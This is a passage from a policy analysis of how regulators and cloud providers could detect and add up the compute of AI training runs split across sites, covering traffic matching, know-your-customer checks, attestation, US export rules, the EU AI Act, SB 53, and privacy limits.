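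The data need not pass directly between the clusters. For Composer 2, a coding model from the software company Cursor, the clusters generating outputs for training were in the United States and Europe. They downloaded parameter changes from a shared storage service and needed no direct connection to the training cluster (*Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026). A monitor would see such a link only if it also measured traffic to and from storage services. It could then look for clusters that fetch new parameters after every training step, which a service that only answers customers has little reason to do.

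### Whether generation counts as training

A classifier that looks for backward passes would probably label the generating machines as inference. Algorithm 1 would still flag the large ones, but the inspector would have to decide what they were used for.

Leaving out the machines that generate tokens would exclude most of the hardware, roughly 80 to 84% of the chips in the run described in the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Their share of the operations could be much smaller, because training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating it. If the developer trains once on every generated token, generation accounts for about a quarter of the operations.

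These figures differ because chips that generate text one token at a time spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. The 1,000-to-one ratio of passes is also misleading, because a training machine can process all the tokens of an attempt in one pass. A monitor that multiplies chips by hours and peak speed would therefore overstate the generating machines' compute much more than the training machines'. The monitor should count generation, because the model learns from those attempts, but it should base the count on measurements of how busy the chips were.

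### One model or several

The argument for adding up all the experts' compute is that the developer releases one model, whose users can draw on everything the experts learned. If a rule counted only the largest expert's compute, a developer could keep adding capabilities without ever reaching the threshold.

But the total compute may overstate how capable the model is at any one skill. Morrison and colleagues' mathematics expert scored 55.8 in mathematics alone, and the combined model scored 56.2. In code, the corresponding scores were 50.4 and 49.9. Adding experts gave the model a wider range of skills without making it noticeably better at either of these. A regulator worried about one dangerous skill might learn more from the compute used to train the seed model and the relevant expert than from the total.

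Shi and colleagues found some evidence that a combined model can outperform the models it is built from. Their four-expert model averaged 71.0 on nine multiple-choice tests, compared with 68.4 for the seed model and no more than 63.8 for any of the separately trained specialists. The gain over the seed model is small, but it came from combining models that each scored lower than the seed. Tasks that need several skills at once could benefit more. The summed compute is therefore a reasonable trigger for a closer look, but a poor estimate of what the combined model can do.

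### Watching research, revising thresholds and attestation

Seferis and Fist recommend that government institutes follow research on decentralised training closely and discuss it regularly with policymakers. On the evidence so far, it would be most useful to track how small the seed model can be and how far specialists can move from it and still combine well. If a seed model with a tenth of the compute were enough, the formula above would allow a total of ten times L, instead of the present one to two times L.

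Regulators could respond by lowering the compute threshold for examining single jobs, or by lowering R. Either change would bring smaller parts under inspection, but it would also mean inspecting more ordinary customers. Changing D would not help detect parts that never communicate.

Their other fallback is hardware-based attestation, in which a chip produces a signed report of what it ran. They describe such methods as potentially stronger than their own, but not yet in use. For separately trained experts, it could work like this:

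1. When a job starts, the chips record a hash of the parameters they load.
2. When it ends, they record a hash of the finished parameters and the number of operations performed.
3. They sign the record with a secret key that the owner cannot extract or copy.
4. The monitor matches the finished parameters of one job with the starting parameters of another, and adds up the compute of all the jobs that led to the final model.

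The amount of traffic and the way the developer moved the files would no longer matter, and the monitor would not need to see the parameters. But any change to the parameters between jobs produces a different hash, so the developer would need a signed record of every step, including averaging and rounding.

Distillation is harder to trace because a specialist can write out examples for another model to learn from without passing it any parameters. Ten billion tokens of such text would take only 20 gigabytes. *Branch and Consolidate* notes that fine-tuning on material prepared in advance can recover most of the specialists' gains when they have stayed close to their common starting point. To count the specialists' compute, the monitor would need a record of where both the training data and the parameters came from. A specialist trained on older chips without attestation would have no signed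 record.

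## Who can add up compute across providers, and what should count?

A monitor needs the records of every part of a training run, whether it links the parts through their traffic or through a shared starting model. If a developer rents from several companies, each company holds only some of those records. The companies could share their records, or a regulator could collect them all. The law could also leave developers to add up their own compute, which is what lawmakers have mostly done so far.

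### Matching the two ends of an exchange

Suppose two of the 600-chip jobs from the earlier ten-job example together train one model with 100 billion parameters. A company called Alder rents the cluster for the first job from provider A, and a company called Birch rents the cluster for the second from provider B. The same developer owns both companies. Each cluster holds a copy of the model, and every 40 minutes the two copies exchange updates at four bits per parameter, or 50 gigabytes in each direction.

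Provider A knows who Alder claims to be, how many chips it rents and for how long. It can also measure the 50 gigabytes sent to an outside address. Public registers usually show which company controls an internet address, so A can find out that the data went to B's network. But only B knows which customer had that address at the time, and whether that customer was renting one server or 600 chips.

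To connect the jobs, the providers would have to compare four kinds of record.

| Record | What it adds | How a developer could spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | A common owner | Shell companies with different names on the paperwork |
| Addresses | Which cluster is at the other end | Sending data through a storage service or a rented server |
| Times | Whether arrivals follow departures | Holding data for a while before passing it on |
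| Volumes | Whether the same amount arrives | Adding filler, or breaking a transfer into pieces |

The comparison could work like this:

1. Provider A lists its large jobs and the outside addresses with which each has exchanged a lot of data.
2. For each address on B's network, A sends B the address and the times and sizes of the transfers.
3. B finds the customer who had the address at those times and checks whether matching transfers arrived.
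4. If they did, both providers report the chips and hours for the two jobs to whoever is adding up the compute.
5. That body asks both customers who owns them and what the jobs are for.

Timing is powerful evidence if the data takes a direct route. Suppose an unrelated cluster at B receives 100 large transfers a day at random times. The chance that one of them starts within five seconds of a particular transfer from Alder is about

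100 × 10 / 86,400 ≈ 1.2%

Alder sends 36 updates a day. The unrelated cluster would match fewer than one of them on average, and the chance that it would match ten or more is about one in 100 billion. Birch's cluster would match all 36. A day of records would be enough to pick out the real connection even among 2,000 jobs, which make two million pairs. Actual transfers are less random than this calculation assumes, because many companies schedule their backups on the hour, so a monitor would need to know each customer's normal traffic.

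The developer can weaken this evidence by sending each update through a rented server that holds it for up to 20 minutes. The monitor would then have to accept any arrival within 20 minutes, and the unrelated cluster would have about a 75% chance of matching each update by accident. The sizes of the updates might still reveal the connection, unless the server also adds filler. But the delay has a drawback for the developer, because each copy of the model would spend up to half of every round working without the other's latest update.

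### Knowing the customer

The providers might not need traffic records if both had already found out who owned Alder and Birch. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, who wrote *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, adapted the checks that banks make. Their scheme has these main parts:

1. The government sets a threshold in total operations. They suggested starting at the compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2.
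2. Providers keep a running total for each customer and begin the checks before the customer reaches the threshold.
3. The customer supplies proof of incorporation and names its directors and beneficial owners, who are the people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it. The provider checks the answers against government registers.
4. The customer explains in general terms what the computing is for and whether it is renting any of it to others. The provider then looks for use that doesn't fit, such as a pattern typical of training when the customer said it would only run a finished model.
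5. The provider reports high-risk customers to the government. Warning signs include unclear funding and a request for much more compute than leading models need.

A threshold at the level of GPT-4, usually estimated at about 2 × 10^25 operations, would not catch Alder, whose job uses about a quarter of that. Egan and Heim expected the scheme to affect only a handful of customers, but it would lose some of that advantage because providers would have to check much smaller customers to catch the parts of a split run.

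Shell companies are the other difficulty. Egan and Heim looked to a US Treasury rule that would make companies disclose who controls them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. So a cloud provider can't count on a federal register to find out who controls an American shell company. It can still ask who is paying, which may show that two companies with different directors have the same source of funds.

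Egan and Heim also warn that American antitrust law may restrict what competing providers can tell each other about their customers. They want the government to publish guidance on this. Reporting to a central body would avoid some of the problem, since Amazon would not have to show Google its customer list.

### From chip-hours to operations

Once someone has linked the jobs, the addition itself is simple. Providers bill by the chip-hour, and the conversion is

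C = n × t × P × u

where n is the number of chips, t is the time in seconds, P is a chip's peak speed, and u is utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that the job achieves. If Alder's chips average 38%, then

600 × (2.1 × 10^7) × 10^15 × 0.38 ≈ 4.8 × 10^24 operations

Birch's job is the same size, so the total is about 9.6 × 10^24, just below the EU's threshold.

The first three numbers come from the bill, but the provider may have to estimate the utilisation, u. If it knows only that u was between 30% and 50%, the total could be from 7.6 × 10^24 to 1.26 × 10^25, and the provider can't tell whether the run exceeded the threshold.

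Heim and colleagues think providers could take on two roles. As record keepers, they would save the figures for investigators to use later. As verifiers, they would check what customers and developers report. They compare providers to airlines, which keep passenger records, check identities and turn some people away. Record keeping would be enough for checking a developer's declared total, but finding an undeclared split requires verification, because somebody has to look for a connection between customers who deny having one.

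### What American law requires of cloud companies

American cloud companies have no general duty to identify their foreign customers or to report when those customers train large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposal from the export-control agency of the US Commerce Department, would have required both, with reports limited to models that could help with cyberattacks. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on "Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities" and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the duties would have extended to foreign resellers, and the proposal rested on two executive orders, including Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked.

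The proposal did not become law, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. In June 2026, *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), stated that cloud providers had no binding obligation to verify their customers or share that information with the government. CNAS thinks providers probably know something about their largest customers, but considers informal knowledge a poor substitute for a proper reporting system.

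Even if the proposal had taken effect, it would have done little about a developer trying to avoid California's law, because it covered foreign customers and both Alder and Birch could be American companies.

The Remote Access Security Act would extend US export controls to the cloud by letting the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require licences for using controlled chips over the internet, as it already does for shipping them. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026), and it then went to the Senate's banking committee (Latham & Watkins, 2026). FDD Action was still urging Congress to pass it in late June (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

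The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since acted without the bill. In 2009 and 2014, it had said that supplying cloud computing was not subject to export controls, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026 and narrows that exemption. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide a significant volume of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Data centres must investigate their customers' direct and indirect ownership. Those already serving companies covered by the rule have 90 days to get a licence.

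### The first rule to add up linked sites

The November rule matters here because it adds up computing across sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the licence requirement begins at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), either in one data centre or across "linked data centers". TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so it has a TPP of roughly 16,000, and the limit is

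12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 H100s

The limit of 750 H100s is close to the rate threshold R of about 900 H100-equivalents that follows from Seferis and Fist's method. Like R, it limits speed, not total compute. At 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s would take nearly thirteen months to reach the EU's threshold and more than ten years to reach California's.

If Alder and Birch belonged to a Chinese company, each would use 9.6 million TPP, which is below the limit, but together they would use 19.2 million. Whether they exceeded the limit would depend on whether their data centres count as linked. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. That description fits a cloud company's own sites well, but it is harder to apply to two competitors whose only connection is a customer who rents from both. The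 customer's software keeps copies of one model synchronised, but the facilities don't otherwise operate as a whole.

The rule also depends on what a company knows. In export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a provider can't ignore obvious signs. But provider A may not know that Alder's traffic goes to another large cluster with the same owner. A traffic threshold like D could help by setting a level above which a provider has to ask.

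The rule has an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. This gives developers a reason to disguise other training as recommender training, and providers a reason to classify the work. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the way compute is added up among the main issues companies should consider commenting on. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so the definition of a link may still change.

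### How AI laws count compute

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 apply their compute thresholds to the model, and neither makes an exception for a model trained at several sites. The developer knows about every site and can add up the compute without measuring any traffic. A monitor is needed only for developers who get the sum wrong or lie about it.

Under Recital 111 of the AI Act, cumulative compute covers activities and methods, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, that are intended to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment. On that wording, a developer who trains eight experts separately and merges them should count the compute for all eight, since each was meant to make the finished model more capable. The developer should likewise count the compute used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning.

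SB 53 counts the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other material modification that the developer makes to an earlier model. Experts that begin as copies of a seed model fit this description fairly well, because each is a modified version of the seed. But the law doesn't mention merging, and a developer could argue that each expert is a separate model and that only one expert's compute counts. That argument seems weak once the developer releases a single model containing all of them. California could clarify this when it reviews the law's definitions.

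Downloaded seed models are a bigger gap. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. In *Branch-Train-MiX*, training after the copies separated took about 30% as much compute as training the seed model. A developer who downloaded a seed model and used compute in the same proportions could therefore stay just under the threshold, even if every job were visible.

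The guidelines also let developers estimate compute from their hardware, much as in the formula above, or from the model's design, as in the 6ND estimate. The result has to be accurate to within 30% in the developer's best judgement. For a reported total of 9.6 × 10^24, that margin runs from 6.7 × 10^24 to 1.25 × 10^25. Most disagreements about utilisation would change the total by less than this, so a regulator would struggle to prove that a developer near the threshold had cheated.

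### What belongs in the sum

The Alder and Birch run is close enough to the EU's threshold that the method of counting decides which side it falls on.

| What the monitor counts | Total operations | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip time at peak speed | 2.5 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Forward and backward passes only (6ND) | 9.6 × 10^24 | No |
| The same, plus 5% of steps repeated after faults | 1.01 × 10^25 | Yes |
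| The same passes, plus recomputed forward passes | 1.28 × 10^25 | Yes |
| The same passes, plus generating five trillion tokens of training text | 1.06 × 10^25 | Yes |
| The same passes, discounted because the copies are apart | 8.4 × 10^24 | No |

Peak speed is useful for deciding whom to inspect, because a provider can calculate it from a bill and the developer can't reduce it. But it is a bad basis for a legal finding. In this example, it puts each half of the run over the threshold on its own.

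It is harder to decide whether to count repeated operations. When a chip fails, the developer usually restarts from the last saved copy of the model and repeats some steps. Developers also save memory by discarding the intermediate results of the forward pass and recomputing them during the backward pass. Doing this throughout the model adds a second forward pass, which raises the total from six operations per parameter for each token to eight. The chips do perform these repeated operations, and a monitor measuring from outside would include them, but they add nothing to what the model learns. If compute is supposed to indicate capability, the legal total should leave them out, and the developer should have to document how many there were.

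Generating training text is different, because the model being trained learns from it. A 100-billion-parameter model uses about 2 × 10^11 operations to generate each token, so generating five trillion tokens takes about 10^24 operations. The EU's wording includes this compute. A monitor could easily miss it, since the generating job looks like ordinary inference and may have finished months before training began.

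There is also a case for discounting the compute when copies of a model synchronise infrequently, because they learn less from the same compute. By Epoch AI's rough rule, using two copies has the same effect as dividing the compute by about 1.15. The discount would be much larger for the $3.8 billion run that Rahman modelled, reducing its total from California's threshold to about a fifth of it.

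Regulators should probably refuse to discount compute for the inefficiency of split training. A discount would reward developers for splitting their runs, and it would depend on extrapolations from small experiments. No threshold makes a similar allowance for other kinds of inefficiency, such as poor training data. A developer who thinks the compute total overstates what a model can do can make a better case with test results, once crossing the threshold has triggered a review.

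### What banks have to add up

Banks have had to add up split transactions for decades. The US Treasury's regulation on cash reports, 31 C.F.R. § 1010.313, requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. The bank has to include all its domestic branches, but it doesn't have to find out what the customer did at another bank.

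Adding up cash is much easier than adding up compute. Cash is interchangeable, so the bank only needs to know whose it is. A company's computing jobs may be unrelated, so Seferis and Fist need to measure the data exchanged between clusters to tell which jobs belong together. The bank also restarts its count every day, whereas training compute accumulates for months.

Under 31 U.S.C. § 5324, a customer who structures transactions with one or more financial institutions to evade reporting requirements commits a crime. Prosecutors can bring a case even if no single bank had enough information to add up the transactions, but they have to prove the customer's purpose. A similar ban on splitting up compute to avoid reporting would suit AI laws well, because the developer always knows that the parts belong together. It would also make whistleblowers more useful, since an employee might have seen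 messages explaining why the company opened a second account.

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act allows financial institutions that have notified the Treasury to share information with each other about suspected money laundering, and protects them from being sued for doing so. A similar law for cloud companies, with explicit protection from antitrust liability, would deal with the obstacle that Egan and Heim describe.

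According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce bank reporting requirements between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports and more evasion by customers. Complying with financial crime rules cost American institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. A compute scheme would have far fewer customers to check, but the banks' experience suggests that providers won't put much effort into finding split runs until someone fines them for missing one.

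### Privacy and the Constitution

The US Constitution may limit compulsory monitoring of customers. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, and several Supreme Court cases bear on the records a business keeps about its customers.

The Supreme Court upheld the cash reporting rules in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). Two years later, in *United States v. Miller*, it held that customers have no protected privacy interest in the records their bank keeps about them. A monthly report of a company's chip-hours looks very similar to these bank records. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Court declined to extend *Miller* to phone location records, because they reveal so much about a person's life. It held that the police generally need a warrant for them, even though the phone company already holds them.

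Traffic records are somewhere in between. The times and sizes of transfers between two rented clusters reveal little about anybody's private life. A log of every address that a cloud customer contacts could reveal much more, especially if the customer runs a service for the public. The monitor would raise fewer privacy concerns if it collected only records of transfers between large AI clusters, which are all the exchange test needs.

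How the government asks for records also matters. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a rule that made hotels show police their guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral party review the demand first. A law that let inspectors search providers' logs at will would have the same weakness. A law that required regular reports above a published threshold, and let providers object to any further demands, would be easier to defend.

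Seferis and Fist suggest voluntary reporting as a first step, but a federal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 2702, generally prohibits companies that sell computing to the public from giving customer records to the government without legal process or the customer's consent. It doesn't prohibit them from giving other private companies records that leave out the contents of communications. Providers could therefore start by matching such records with each other or through a private clearing house, but reporting them to a government agency would require a law or a consent clause in customers' contracts.

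### Trade secrets

Developers have commercial reasons to object, because a competitor could learn a lot from the providers' records even though they contain no code or data. If a competitor knew or guessed that Alder compressed its updates to four bits, it could work out from the 50-gigabyte transfers that the model had 100 billion parameters. The number of chips and the start date would suggest when to expect the model. Several of the largest cloud companies develop models themselves, so this information could end up with a direct competitor.

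Replacing names and addresses with hashes gives only limited protection. The older, still common kind of internet address has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so a computer can quickly hash them all and find the match. The providers would need a secret key, or a cryptographic method that reveals only the entries two lists have in common. They could then exchange disguised addresses first and reveal times, sizes and chip counts only for the pairs that matched, so they would disclose almost nothing about customers with no suspicious links.

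Egan and Heim expect industry to strongly resist requirements that seriously affect privacy, and they recall the 2016 dispute between Apple and the FBI. Some cloud companies already sell confidential computing, which technically prevents them from seeing what a customer is doing. It would hide the contents of Alder's job, but not the bill or the amount of traffic leaving the cluster.

### Providers abroad

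If provider B were in another country, A's government might have no power to make B answer. Heim and colleagues think oversight of providers depends on many countries adopting it, since developers could otherwise move to places with weaker rules. In banking, the Financial Action Task Force sets common standards and names countries that don't follow them, and the Egmont Group connects 166 national financial intelligence units. Building anything similar for compute would take years, and the countries with the most chips are rivals.

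The November rule gets around this by applying to overseas data centres that use American technology. It covers foreign-made equipment with any American content, and chips whose owner starts serving restricted customers after the original export. BIS also threatens consequences, including import restrictions, for countries that tolerate evasion. This gives the United States a way to demand records from foreign providers, as long as they need American chips. It would work less well on data centres with Chinese chips, and other governments may resist giving Washington information about their companies' customers.

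### Clusters that developers own

Some developers train on their own clusters instead of renting. Only the developer then has the billing records, node readings and traffic logs for all its sites. Adding up the compute is easiest in this case, but only the developer can do it, and it has a reason to misreport the total.

Egan and Heim suggest that large technology companies using their own AI chips could follow the same record-keeping rules as cloud providers. An auditor could check these records, but the company could alter them first. Electricity bills and chip purchase records are harder to falsify because other companies have copies. If a developer reports 9.6 × 10^24 operations but has bought enough chips and power for five times that, an auditor can ask what the remaining chips and power were used for.

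A developer could also combine the two by training one copy of the model on its own cluster and the other on a cluster rented under a different name. The cloud company would then have records for half of the run and would see traffic going to an address outside any cloud. It could report that a large job was exchanging data with an unidentified site, and the regulator would have to find out who owned the site and what was there. A chip registry like the one Rahman recommends would help with that.
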